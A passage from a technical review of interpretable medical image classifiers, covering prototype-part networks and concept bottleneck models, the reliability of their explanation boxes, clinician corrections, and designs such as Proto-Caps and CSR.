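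Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed photographs cut the success rate of the noise search to 34% and 27%, but it also cut accuracy from 76% to 56% for one network and from 80% to 59% for the other. Compressing a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species, left accuracy on the original photographs at 76% to 78% and made the scores less erratic, though not fully stable. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

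### Birds that match cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, trained ProtoViT to classify birds, then replaced all its prototypes with the most similar vectors from photographs of cars and fine-tuned the network. ProtoViT is a prototype-part network built on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small patches. The best of three versions classified 85.7% of the birds correctly with car prototypes, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. The smallest version's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

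In one explanation, the most important evidence that a bird was a least auklet was its eye's similarity to a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Anyone can see that a headlight is irrelevant to identifying a bird. But if a melanoma prototype were an equally arbitrary patch of skin, a dermatologist might well find some resemblance and accept the match.

The car prototypes probably work for the same reason as the random concepts that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, because the last layer can classify from any scores that differ enough between classes. Ordinary training is less likely to produce such prototypes, since projection usually takes each prototype from a training image of its own class. Still, the experiment shows that high accuracy and high similarity scores are not evidence that a prototype is meaningful.

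PIP-Net stores no prototype vectors, so nobody can swap them. Its ability to abstain was a poor safeguard when Baniecki and Biecek gave bird photographs to PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays. The networks accepted about 65% of the photographs as familiar and never abstained. The researchers also showed that someone who controls the training can make a hidden mark change PIP-Net's diagnosis without the explanation revealing it.

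### Do people see the same likeness?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how similar each prototype looked to the region it had matched in a bird photograph. They recruited 50 participants online for each study and hid the species names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, or practically none.

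Kim, Meister and colleagues found no significant correlation for ProtoPNet either, in two separate tests. But the correlations and p-values they report are consistent with about ten data points, which is too few to rule out moderate agreement.

When participants saw one prediction with its ProtoPNet explanation, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct species. On photographs that the network had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would give 25%. Prototypes therefore did worse in this task than the heatmaps they were meant to improve on, but the comparison is rough because each method had its own simplified display.

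*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's design for hiding the similarity values and sorting the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks classify an image. It also argues that people are unreliable at giving fine-grained numerical ratings to vague qualities. The paper has a conflict of interest because it proposes a rival method, but noisy ratings would lower the correlation with the network's scores. The participants were also not bird experts. Specialists might recognise a likeness that others miss, and a later section reports how radiologists rated prototypes of medical images.

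### One prototype, several meanings

A person can also misread a prototype that matches more than one part of an object. One way to check for this is to collect the patches that match the prototype best and count how many show the same part. If eight of ten patches overlap a beak and two overlap a wing, the prototype has a purity of 0.8. In a mammogram, the parts might be a mass's margin, its interior and the surrounding tissue, but someone would have to outline them first.

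Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, used a broader version of this test. They retrained ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool (which shares prototypes between classes) on photographs of birds, other animals and cars. For the birds, they recorded which parts each prototype's highlighted region covered across the whole test set, not just in its best matches. Consistency was low for all three designs, though slightly better for PIP-Net. A prototype might appear to show one thing in a single photograph but usually covered several across the test set.

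This is compatible with what Chen and colleagues found, because they looked only at the nearest patches. Schlinge and colleagues make the same point about PIP-Net. Its original purity scores came from the ten nearest training images and were much better than its consistency across the test set. Consistency across the test set matters more to a clinician, because a new patient's image will rarely be among a prototype's ten best matches.

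Their results come from non-medical images and may be somewhat pessimistic. On birds and cars, their networks were roughly 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than in the original papers. They also gave PIP-Net a 7 by 7 grid instead of 28 by 28, so each position covered 16 times the area, which could make a prototype less specific.

#### Duplicates

A prototype can be pure and still add nothing if another prototype already represents the same feature. *This looks like what?* traces many duplicates to the early practice of giving every class a fixed number of prototypes. If a disease has three visible signs and the network must learn ten prototypes for it, some will probably overlap.

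Duplicate prototypes make an explanation look stronger than it is. Suppose three melanoma prototypes all represent the same ragged edge, and each adds 1.0 to the melanoma score. The dermatologist sees three pieces of evidence when there is only one. Duplicates also make the weights hard to interpret. If two prototypes always have the same score, weights of +3 and −2 give the same total as weights of +1 and 0, but the first pair makes one copy look like evidence against melanoma. Baniecki and Biecek found such contradictory weights in their bird network.

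Later designs reduce duplication by merging prototypes, sharing them between classes or penalising the network for using too many. But according to *This looks like what?*, nobody knows how to find the best number of prototypes. Adding more lets the network learn more meaningful ones but makes the list harder to read.

#### Background

Chen and colleagues noticed that some ProtoPNet prototypes showed background, such as sky or branches, and proposed pruning them after training. Schlinge and colleagues tested pruning on bird images. It removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, but the remaining ones overlapped the background about as much as before. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which they take as a sign that the pruned prototypes had played a significant role. The drop is weak evidence for this because it is smaller than the variation between their training runs.

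Pruning is also risky in medicine. A rule that discards everything outside a lesion's outline would remove shortcuts, but it would also remove real signs, such as the shadow below a lesion on breast ultrasound.

### Colour, texture or shape?

Even when a prototype has one meaning, it can be unclear whether the network matched colour, texture or shape. The rectangular box makes this worse because it usually contains several features.

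Showing several training patches for each prototype helps. If all the patches are bluish but their edges have different shapes, the network probably matched them by colour. The user still has to guess, though, and the patches may have more than one thing in common. LucidPPN, another design covered in *This looks like what?*, makes colour an explicit part of the explanation but leaves out texture and shape.

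A more direct approach is to change one property of the image and recompute the similarity score. Suppose a mole matches a melanoma prototype with a score of 1.10. If the score falls to 0.30 when the photograph is turned grey but only to 1.05 when its fine texture is smoothed, the match depended mostly on colour. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method, which changes the whole image and so works even if the box is in the wrong place. However, part of any drop in the score could occur because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on.

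Written descriptions would show even more clearly what a prototype represents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a study of mammograms and colorectal polyps, reports an attempt to link prototypes to written descriptions of polyps, but lists this link among the problems that remain. No single description will fit a prototype that covers several features.

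### Why the box can be in the wrong place

In a 7 by 7 grid over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity map shows each score at its own cell, but the score depends on a much wider area of the photograph.

A position over a mole's lower edge can have a high score because of a ruler in the corner of the photograph. The score can depend on any pixel in the position's receptive field, the area of the image from which its value is computed. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that in these networks the receptive field may cover the entire image. If every layer computes each value from a 3 by 3 block of values in the layer below, a value depends on 3 by 3 pixels after one layer, 5 by 5 after two, and 2n + 1 by 2n + 1 after n. Layers that shrink the grid make the receptive field grow faster, because neighbouring positions then lie further apart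 in the photograph.

The same problem affects most of the medical designs described earlier. XProtoNet's outlines also come from positions on a grid, so they show where the network combined its vectors, but pixels outside the outlines may also have shaped those vectors. For IAIA-BL, the 94% figure means that its strongest matches lay within the breast mass on the enlarged map, but the evidence for those matches could still have come from outside the mass.

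#### Changing only what is outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, define the problem precisely. For an image x and a prototype p, the misalignment is

Δ = max ‖ sim(p, f(x)) − sim(p, f(x̄)) ‖

Here f(x) is the feature map, sim gives the grid of similarity scores, and x̄ is any version of the image that differs from x only outside the marked region. If Δ is zero, nothing outside the region can affect the scores. A larger Δ means that pixels outside the region can change the scores more.

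Nobody can try every possible change, so their benchmark searches for a damaging one. It takes the prototype that best matches a bird photograph, draws the usual box, and alters only the pixels outside the box to lower the similarity score. It then records how far the score drops, how far the box moves, how many prototypes of other species overtake the original one, and how much accuracy changes. For example, a drop from 4.0 to 1.0 is a 75% loss, all of it caused by pixels that the explanation left out.

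Like the noise used by Hoffmann and colleagues, these changes are a worst case. But the pixels inside the box stay the same, so any drop in the score proves that the score also depends on pixels outside it. The drop does not measure how much those outside pixels mattered in the unaltered photograph.

#### Deleting the marked pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the similarity score. They blacked out the most highlighted pixels in small steps, up to 2% of the image, and measured the average fraction of the score that remained. A fraction near 1 means that removing those pixels barely changed the score. They also counted the patches that were almost all background, with less than 5% of their area on the bird.

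The table compares enlarged similarity maps with relevance propagation, a method that traces a score back to the pixels. All figures are for matched patches in test photographs of birds. Both networks used the same type of image layers.

| Network | How the patch was found | Similarity remaining | Patches on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Enlarged map | 0.71 | 8.8% |
| ProtoPNet | Relevance propagation | 0.61 | 8.0% |
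| ProtoPNet | Random pixels | 0.93 | – |
| ProtoTree | Enlarged map | 0.95 | 51.9% |
| ProtoTree | Relevance propagation | 0.65 | 0.5% |
| ProtoTree | Random pixels | 0.98 | – |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map was barely better than picking pixels at random. It also made the network look badly biased, because more than half of the matches appeared to be on the background, compared with almost none under relevance propagation. Similarly, 35.4% of the prototypes themselves appeared to be on background in the enlarged maps, compared with 0.5% under relevance propagation. A developer who trusted the boxes might have discarded many good prototypes. A misplaced box could also land on the bird and hide a real shortcut.

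The gap was much smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped its photographs to the bird, leaving less background that a box could cover. Many medical images are not cropped so tightly. In a full chest X-ray or mammogram, the finding may occupy a small part of the image, so a box can more easily miss it.

### Repairs and their limits

**Relevance propagation** starts with the similarity score at the best-matching position and divides it among the numbers that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. For example, if two inputs contribute 4 and 2 to a value of 6, the first receives two thirds of that value's relevance and the second receives one third. The version for prototype networks adds a rule for the layer that computes similarity.

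This improves the picture without changing the network or its accuracy. But it is a saliency method applied after training, which prototype networks were supposed to make unnecessary. It therefore needs the same faithfulness tests as any other heatmap, and the results so far are mixed. Schlinge and colleagues added noise outside the regions it marked and recorded how the scores and maps changed. The marked regions were most accurate for PIP-Net. For ProtoPNet, they missed some of the wider area that influenced the match, and they were least reliable for ProtoPool.

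**Training for alignment** changes the network instead. Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside a prototype's matched region blanked out, and penalise the network if the two grids of similarity scores differ. They also cover random rectangles in some training images with grey or noise, so that the network learns not to depend on distant parts of the image. They report that this reduces misalignment, and it should work with any network that computes a similarity map from the full image. For a hospital, this seems better than a new way of drawing the box because it addresses what the score depends on, though it doesn't make the patches look more alike to a person.

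**Small receptive fields** solve the problem by limiting each vector to pixels within a short distance, so a box of that size must contain every pixel that affected the score. BagNet, an ordinary classifier that HIVE also tested, collects its evidence from small regions of the image, and a prototype-part network could use image layers with the same restriction. The network would then lose the wider context it needs for large findings such as an enlarged heart.

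The right box size also depends on the network. In the deletion tests, Xu-Darme and colleagues found that blacking out about 2% of the image removed most of the similarity for prototypes in one version of ProtoPNet. That is the area of one cell in a 7 by 7 grid, though the pixels need not lie in a single cell. Another version and ProtoTree each needed about 7%, or more than three cells.

### What happens on medical images

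The evidence from medicine is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. *This looks like what?* reports that prototype networks in medical applications have trouble capturing the relevant region. They learn many irrelevant prototypes and few that are both pure and unique, and the patches they display align poorly with the image.

The study of mammograms and polyps compared prototypes with boxes drawn by physicians. It divided the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered, and found an average of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.29. For two boxes of the same size, 0.25 would mean that 40% of each box overlapped the other. Because the measure can't go below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average suggests that many prototypes barely overlapped the physicians' boxes while others matched them well.

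An average overlap score of 0.25 only weakly supports the study's conclusion that its prototypes correspond visually to clinically relevant regions. But the score also penalizes prototypes for showing only part of a finding, which is what they are meant to do. A prototype that covered exactly a quarter of a polyp and nothing else would score only 0.25. The share of each prototype that lies inside the physician's box would be more informative, though neither figure would show whether the network used those pixels.

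A badly placed prototype can be hard to interpret. In one network that estimated a fetus's age from brain ultrasound, a random sample of prototypes showed background and skull instead of the parts of the brain that change with age. The network might have relied on a shortcut, or it might have used the skull for a good reason, because a fetus's head grows with age. The boxes might also have been misplaced, as many of ProtoTree's were, while the scores came from the brain. To find out, a developer would have to black out the skull and the brain separately and see which change altered the similarity scores.

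## What can a clinician check and correct in a single case?

A dermatologist can't run experiments on the model during a consultation, so she can't do some of the checks described so far. The table shows which ones she can do for the mole in the earlier worked examples. The concept bottleneck model scored that mole 0.9 for an atypical pigment network, 0.7 for a blue-white veil and 0.1 for regular globules.

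| What she wants to know | Concept bottleneck model | Prototype-part network |
|---|---|---|
| Is the finding present? | By looking, because the score names the finding. | By looking, once she has worked out which finding the patch represents. |
| Is the location right? | Nobody can judge from scores alone. If the model draws a map, she can see whether it covers the finding, but only a developer can test whether the network used that region. | She can see whether the box covers the finding. Only a developer can test whether the score came from inside the box. |
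| Does it deserve its weight in the diagnosis? | By looking at the weight, she can judge its direction. Judging its size takes test data. | She can check the addition. Judging the weight takes test data. |
| Did anything unnamed contribute? | Nobody can judge from the explanation. A developer can test for it. | Nobody can judge from the explanation. A developer can test for it. |
| Is the matched patch apt? | There is no patch. | She can see whether the patches look alike. Only a developer can test whether the network matched the feature she sees. |
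| Is an expected finding absent? | By looking, if the finding is on the list. | Nobody can judge from the explanation. |

A dermatologist knows that a veil counts towards melanoma, so she would object to a negative weight. But she can't tell from a single case whether the weight should be 1.5 or 0.8, because that depends on how often moles with and without a veil turn out to be melanomas when their other findings are the same.

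The two explanations differ most over findings the model did not detect. A concept bottleneck model reports a score for every concept, including those it did not detect. If the dermatologist sees regular globules and reads "regular globules: 0.1", she has caught an error that made the mole look more dangerous. In the prototype-part network, the only sign of the same error is a similarity of 0.22 to the naevus prototype, which could mean that the network missed the globules or that the prototype represents something else. PIP-Net's explanation of a single image lists only the prototypes it found, so a missed finding doesn't appear at all.

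### Which concepts to correct first

Most experiments on interventions simulate the clinician by replacing predicted concept scores with the labels in the dataset. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for a bird-identification model with 112 concepts. They needed 43 corrections to halve the error when they corrected concepts in random order, but 12 when they started with the scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

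Another of their rules also considers the diagnosis. For each concept, it estimates how far the output would move if someone set the concept to 0 or to 1, and weights the two results by the model's own probability for each value:

priority = (1 − ĉ) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉ is the concept score, ŷ is the current prediction, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions after setting the concept to 0 or 1. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For the mole, the priorities are 0.049 for the veil, 0.042 for the atypical network and 0.034 for the globules. Under both rules, the dermatologist would check the veil first. If the veil's weight were 0.1 instead of 1.5, correcting it would hardly change the prediction, and the atypical network would come first under the second rule. Skirzyński and colleagues likewise use a limited number of corrections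 on the concepts most likely to change the prediction.

Both rules can miss confident mistakes. If the model gives a score of 0.02 to a veil that is plainly there, the veil goes near the bottom of the list. Shin and colleagues found that correcting the most inaccurate scores first worked very well, but they treat this as unavailable in practice because it requires knowing the true values. A dermatologist can come close to it by checking a short list of scores against the mole in front of her.

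The rules could also help a radiologist who has many scans to review. Shin and colleagues found that sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images usually worked better than allowing the same number for each image, because more corrections could go to the hard cases.

### How far the error falls

Correcting every concept brought the bird model's error down to 0%, but the simulated corrections entered what is typical of the species, which a person could know only by first identifying the bird. Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels, and Shin and colleagues did the same, taking the majority value for each species. When they used each photograph's own labels instead, correcting concepts at random or by uncertainty did not reduce the error.

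Medical findings vary between patients with the same disease, so the results on skin photographs are more relevant. Shin and colleagues trained models to separate benign from malignant conditions using 22 of the SkinCon concepts. After they corrected all 22, the error averaged over the two classes was still around 29%, compared with 50% for guessing. With sequential or joint training, corrections raised the error, regardless of the rule used to choose which concepts to correct.

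An incomplete list of concepts probably explains much of this. In artificial data, Shin and colleagues reached zero error by correcting every concept when the list was complete, but the error stayed at about 13% when they hid half of the concepts. A skin lesion described as a "plaque" or an "ulcer" may be benign or malignant, so a dermatologist could agree with every concept score and the model's diagnosis could still be wrong.

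Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, built a medical model designed to accept corrections. They used 1,709 ultrasound images from 579 children with suspected appendicitis. A child usually has several images, and one view may not show every finding. According to the project's code page, *semi supervised multiview cbm*, the model extracts features from each view and combines them before predicting the concepts and the diagnosis. A doctor can therefore correct a finding once for the child instead of once for each image.

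The appendicitis model reached an AUROC of 0.80, about the same as comparable black-box models on the same data, so allowing corrections did not reduce accuracy here. That AUROC measures the model's own predictions, not what a doctor could achieve by correcting them.

### When a true correction makes the diagnosis worse

Because of leakage, accurately correcting a concept score can produce a wrong diagnosis. In the earlier example of the large and small moles, the small one had a veil score of 0.58 and a 0.12 probability of melanoma. Suppose that mole is benign, and the dermatologist sees its veil and sets the score to 1. Because the model multiplies the score by 100, the total rises from −2 to 40, and the probability of melanoma becomes almost 1.

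Even without leakage, a correction can also make a prediction worse if two errors had been cancelling out. Suppose a melanoma has a veil but no atypical network, and the model scores the network at 0.9 and the veil and globules at 0. With the weights from the first worked example, the probability of melanoma is 0.57. If the dermatologist corrects only the network score, the probability drops to 0.18. If she also corrects the veil score, it rises to 0.50.

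When concepts are correlated, correcting only some of them may make the model's diagnosis unreliable. For example, if spiculated margins and shadowing almost always occurred together in training, correcting the margin score but leaving a wrong shadowing score gives the diagnosis predictor a combination that was rare or absent in its training data.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often partial corrections do harm. Their bird models had 50 concepts and a side channel. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and tracked the average loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right species. The models trained to predict well once all 50 concepts were correct ended up better than they started, but in 91.2% of the orders their loss rose above its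 starting level at some point.

The rises were common but small, with an average maximum of 0.0054. They were larger when the list of concepts left more of the task unexplained. Verghese and colleagues think this happens because the diagnosis predictor learns to rely on particular combinations of concept scores and side-channel information, and a correction breaks these combinations by changing only the score. To reduce the problem, they added a training penalty for any single correction that raises the loss. The penalty cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and barely changed accuracy.

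Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, repeated the experiment and questioned the remedy. Harm can fall because a model hardly responds to corrections, or because its first prediction is worse and corrections have less room to damage it. In all 80 concept sets they tested, the penalty reduced harm but increased the loss, and almost all of that increase was present before any correction. They could match the penalty's effect on the worst harm, with a lower loss, by training a model without it and shrinking that model's response to corrections, typically to 13% of the original size.

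Lai and colleagues found a similar problem in breast ultrasound, using three image collections with expert labels for six BI-RADS fields. They compared models trained on the average outcome of possible corrections with models trained on the worst outcome, starting both from the same prediction. Training on the worst outcome reduced the harm from corrections but reduced the benefit by about twice as much. On one collection, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073. For scale, raising the probability of the right diagnosis from 0.50 to 0.52 lowers the loss by 0.039.

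In one of their cases, a benign lesion, correcting the shape or the margin moved both models towards the right diagnosis, but correcting the calcifications moved both away from it. A radiologist would see the probability change each time and have no way to tell which change to trust.

These models predicted concepts poorly. On one dataset, always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate for every field. Better concept predictions might change the results. In a separate test on 146 cases, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Still, a hospital comparing models should ask how often corrections fix a wrong diagnosis, as well as how rarely they change a right one to a wrong one.

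### When the entry is wrong

A clinician can also enter a false value, most easily by marking a concept as absent when it just can't be seen. Shin and colleagues tested this on bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. They followed the common practice of setting a concept to zero (absent) when the annotator was unsure of it, for example because the wing was out of sight. The error rose to more than seven times its starting level.

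If hair hides part of a mole's border, a clinician who enters 0 for "irregular border" would give the model false evidence that the mole is benign. The interface needs a "can't tell" option that leaves the model's own score in place.

Even an accurate entry can lead the model to a wrong diagnosis. Most black terns have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues' model learned from labels that gave every black tern black underparts, so entering "white" for a tern with white underparts could lead to the wrong species. Models trained on class-level priors might similarly misclassify a melanoma if a clinician correctly enters that the usual findings are absent.

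### Switching off a prototype

A prototype-part network offers no equivalent of a concept correction. The dermatologist can correct the value for a veil because a veil is either present or absent, but she has no right value to enter in place of a similarity of 1.10 to a patch from someone else's melanoma. She could delete that match from the sum, which would lower the mole's probability of melanoma from 0.91 to 0.67. But deleting it amounts to setting the similarity to zero, which would mean that the two patches were infinitely far apart.

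Researchers instead disable the prototype by setting its weights in the last layer to zero. Every patient's diagnosis uses those weights, so this changes the model for everyone. A concept correction replaces a number computed from one patient's image and leaves the model unchanged. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* describes an exception, a 2023 design with a memory that reapplies past corrections to similar new images. That would save work, but it could also spread one doctor's mistake to other patients.

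Nauta and colleagues tested disabling prototypes in their medical study of PIP-Net. Half of the benign lesions in their skin photographs appear with a coloured calibration chart, and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn that a chart means "benign". They found 43 prototypes that often responded to the charts. To check whether these prototypes affected the diagnosis, they pasted charts into photographs of cancers and tested the network before and after disabling the prototypes.

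| Test photographs | Correct, original network | Correct, chart prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All benign lesions | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| Benign lesions with a chart | 100% | 99.9% |
| Malignant lesions | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant lesions with a pasted chart | 9.1% | 65.7% |

With a chart in the picture, the original network missed most of the cancers it had previously detected. Disabling the chart prototypes restored nearly all of these detections without retraining. The network still detected slightly fewer cancers with a chart than without one, so charts may have continued to influence it through other prototypes.

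Adapting the network had modest side effects across the test set, where it caught about eight more cancers and wrongly flagged about 27 more benign lesions. For benign lesions with a chart, the average explanation shrank from 13.6 prototypes to 2.6, which is far easier to read.

The network for hip X-rays was harder to correct. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture, 20 responded only to a particular view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient can't move. The edge of the bed was visible in some of these images. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so the network could predict a fracture from the view without detecting the break itself. When Nauta and colleagues disabled these prototypes, about half of the images with that view scored zero, and the network abstained. Abstaining is better than basing a diagnosis on the type of view, but it leaves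 some of the patients most likely to have a fracture without an answer.

### What explanations can expose

The hip result is better evidence than the skin result that explanations can reveal shortcuts, because Nauta and colleagues found the hip shortcut by looking through the prototypes. They had chosen the skin photographs because the charts were a known problem, and they located the chart prototypes with outlines that other researchers had drawn.

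A concept bottleneck model would be less likely to reveal either one. Its explanation contains only the concepts on its list, and nobody lists "calibration chart" as a sign of a benign mole. If the chart lowered the score for "blue-white veil", the dermatologist might notice that the score was wrong, but not why. Prototypes can show her a feature nobody thought to list, but only if it is visible in a patch, and the experiment with compressed bird photographs showed that some shortcuts are not.

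Prototypes also exposed labelling errors. In the set of X-rays from various parts of the body, any image with metal hardware counts as "abnormal". But a prototype for such hardware appeared in a hand X-ray labelled "normal", evidently by mistake. Developers can use prototypes to search thousands of training images for suspicious labels.

Deciding which prototypes are shortcuts still takes medical knowledge, and Nauta and colleagues had help from a trauma surgeon. The most common fracture prototype for ankles was reassuring because it sat on the fibula, where a standard type of break occurs. The most important one for hips sat on the joint itself, often above the break. It might have responded to white lines that indicate worn bone, a plausible sign of fracture risk because wear and fracture risk both increase with age. The prototype would then be detecting a risk factor rather than a fracture,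 and the researchers left open whether it was a shortcut.

### An interface for hospital staff

The hospital group that supplied these X-rays later built an interface for PIP-Net, which Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback*. Users can accept or reject an explanation for a suspected hip fracture, mark the correct area themselves, and view similar images from the training data. The interface also runs YOLO, a detector that marks suspected fractures directly, so that users can compare its results with PIP-Net's.

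The marks are meant for refining the models later, so they do not correct the current case. They were also hard to standardise. Some users drew areas too large and imprecise to train on, while others drew areas so small that the model looked worse than it was.

Most users were satisfied with the interface, but all thought YOLO classified and explained better than PIP-Net. Geerdink and colleagues do not report how many people took part. Still, the preference suggests that for a fracture, which appears in a specific location, clinicians may find a mark on the break more useful than a set of matching patches.

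### The time and skill each check takes

Shin and colleagues used the bird dataset's records to estimate that labelling one concept takes about 0.7 seconds. At that rate, checking 22 skin concepts would take about 15 seconds. Clinicians would probably need longer, because deciding whether a lesion's margin is indistinct is much harder than seeing that a wing is black.

| Check | Who can do it | What it involves |
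|---|---|---|
| Confirm or correct a concept | A clinician trained to read that type of image | One judgement per concept, during the consultation |
| Compare matched patches | The same clinician | On average 2.5 prototypes for an ankle X-ray and 13.8 for a skin photograph, in PIP-Net |
| Look for shortcuts among all prototypes | A specialist and a developer together | Between 29 and 119 prototypes in PIP-Net, before use and after any retraining |
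| Test whether a region or an unnamed feature affected a score | A developer with access to the network | Altering images and rerunning the network |
| Judge the weights, or retest after disabling a prototype | A developer or statistician | A test set with confirmed diagnoses |

Grouping mutually exclusive descriptors can reduce the number of judgements a clinician has to make. Lai and colleagues use 24 ultrasound descriptors, but most belong to fields where only one value can apply. Choosing one shape rules out the others, so a radiologist can settle all 24 descriptors with six decisions.

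Those decisions take experience. In the study by Lai and colleagues, a breast radiologist and a breast sonographer, with eight and nine years of practice, labeled every image independently, and a reader with 16 years of experience settled their disagreements. A clinician correcting a model during a consultation has no such panel, so her correction of a borderline finding may be no more reliable than the score it replaces.

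## Does combining concepts with prototypes make the explanation easier to check?

Several designs learn separate prototypes for each concept, which adds the example image that a concept score lacks and the feature name that a prototype lacks. A radiologist who sees "spiculation" beside an earlier patient's nodule knows which feature to compare and can see what the network treats as spiculation. If that nodule has a smooth edge, she has reason to distrust the score. The spatially grounded models described earlier mark a region for each concept but don't show an example.

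### Proto-Caps: an example for every score

*Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2023) introduced Proto-Caps, a network that rates how likely a lung nodule is to be cancer from a 32 by 32 pixel crop of a CT scan. The network learned from LIDC-IDRI, a public set of 1,018 scans. Up to four radiologists had rated each nodule's malignancy from 1 to 5 and scored eight concepts, including spiculation, roundness and margin sharpness.

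The image layers turn the crop into eight vectors called capsules, one for each concept. Each concept has several prototypes for every possible score. To score spiculation, for example, the network finds the prototype nearest to the spiculation capsule. It then reports the spiculation score that radiologists gave the nodule the prototype came from, and shows the doctor that nodule.

The journal version of *Proto-Caps* (Gallée et al., 2025) joins the eight chosen prototype vectors and computes the malignancy rating from them with a single layer. The new nodule therefore affects the rating only through the choice of prototypes.

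Training in the 2023 version minimises this sum:

malignancy error + 0.512 · outline error + concept error + 0.125 · (cluster cost + 0.1 · separation cost)

The malignancy error compares the prediction with the spread of the radiologists' ratings, so the network also learns where they disagreed. The outline error measures how well the capsules reproduce the nodule's outline. The last two loss terms work much as in ProtoPNet, but they separate different scores for the same concept instead of different diagnoses.

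In the 2025 version, the malignancy rating was within one point of the radiologists' rating for 93.1% of nodules. A similar network with concept scores but no prototypes reached 86.4%, and the best ordinary network in the comparison reached 92.3%. Concept accuracy ranged from 86.7% for the margin to 99.4% for internal structure. One point is a generous allowance on a five-point scale, because always answering 3 would count as correct for every nodule rated 2, 3 or 4. The 2023 study also excluded nodules with an average rating of 3, the ones radiologists would most want help with.

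The prototypes did not improve accuracy. In the 2023 study, the network scored 93.0% with them and 93.7% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Proto-Caps needs few concept labels. The 2025 version averaged 94.0% on the concepts when only 190 training samples (1% of the total) had concept scores, and 92.2% when all of them did. It still needed a malignancy rating and an outline for every sample.

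### Do the eight examples explain the rating?

Gallée et al. tested faithfulness by using the correctness of each concept score to predict whether the malignancy rating was correct. The predictions were right for 94.1% of nodules, which they call a strong relationship. But the rating was correct for 93.1% of nodules, so always predicting "correct" would have done almost as well. A reviewer of the first submission had asked for more robust statistical tests of the link between concepts and rating, according to PeerJ Computer Science's *Review History*.

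They also compared the weights that turn capsules into concept scores with the weights that turn them into a malignancy rating. The average correlation was 0.62, which suggests that the two calculations use much of the same information, but the rating could still depend considerably on something else.

Information beyond the concept scores can leak into the diagnosis through the choice of prototype. The 2025 version has 16 prototypes for each score, so two nodules can both score 4 for spiculation but match different prototypes. The last layer receives the prototype vectors, not the scores, so it can rate the two nodules differently. When Gallée et al. trained the network without concept labels, its malignancy accuracy was still 92.4%, so accurate malignancy ratings are not evidence that the capsules represent the named concepts.

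The picture may also differ from what the network used. The 2023 version replaces each prototype vector with the vector of a real training nodule, as ProtoPNet does. The 2025 version keeps the learned vector and shows the nearest training nodule, which only approximates it. Gallée et al. recommend keeping the learned vector, but replacing the vectors gave an accuracy of 93.3% with capsules of the same size, so a hospital could use the more faithful version with no apparent loss of accuracy.

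Proto-Caps also shows the whole nodule without marking a region. A radiologist who sees the word "spiculation" knows to look at the nodule's edge, but can't tell from the explanation whether the network used the edge.

### Concept-based similarity reasoning: examples with a location

*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) presents CSR, a network that compares regions of an image with examples of each concept. Each training image needs a diagnosis and a list of the concepts present, but no boxes marking where they are.

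1. An ordinary network learns to predict the concepts and produces a map for each one, showing where its evidence is strongest.
2. For each concept in a training image, CSR averages the vectors in the feature map, giving more weight to positions where that concept's map is strong. The result is one vector that describes, for example, the opacity in that X-ray.
3. CSR learns 100 prototypes per concept from these vectors, then replaces each prototype with the nearest real one so that it has an image to show.
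4. A final layer learns to compute the diagnosis from the similarity scores.

The third step minimises this loss for each vector:

−log(exp(λ · s_own) / Σⱼ exp(λ · sⱼ))

Here sⱼ is the vector's cosine similarity to the prototypes of concept j, weighted toward the nearest prototypes, and s_own is the value for the vector's own concept. Suppose there are two concepts and λ is 10. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its own concept and 0.5 to the other has a loss of 0.05. If both similarities are 0.8, the loss is 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore separates the concepts.

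For a new image, CSR computes a similarity map for every prototype and keeps the highest value in each map. The doctor sees the best-matching prototype for each concept, with the matching regions highlighted in both images.

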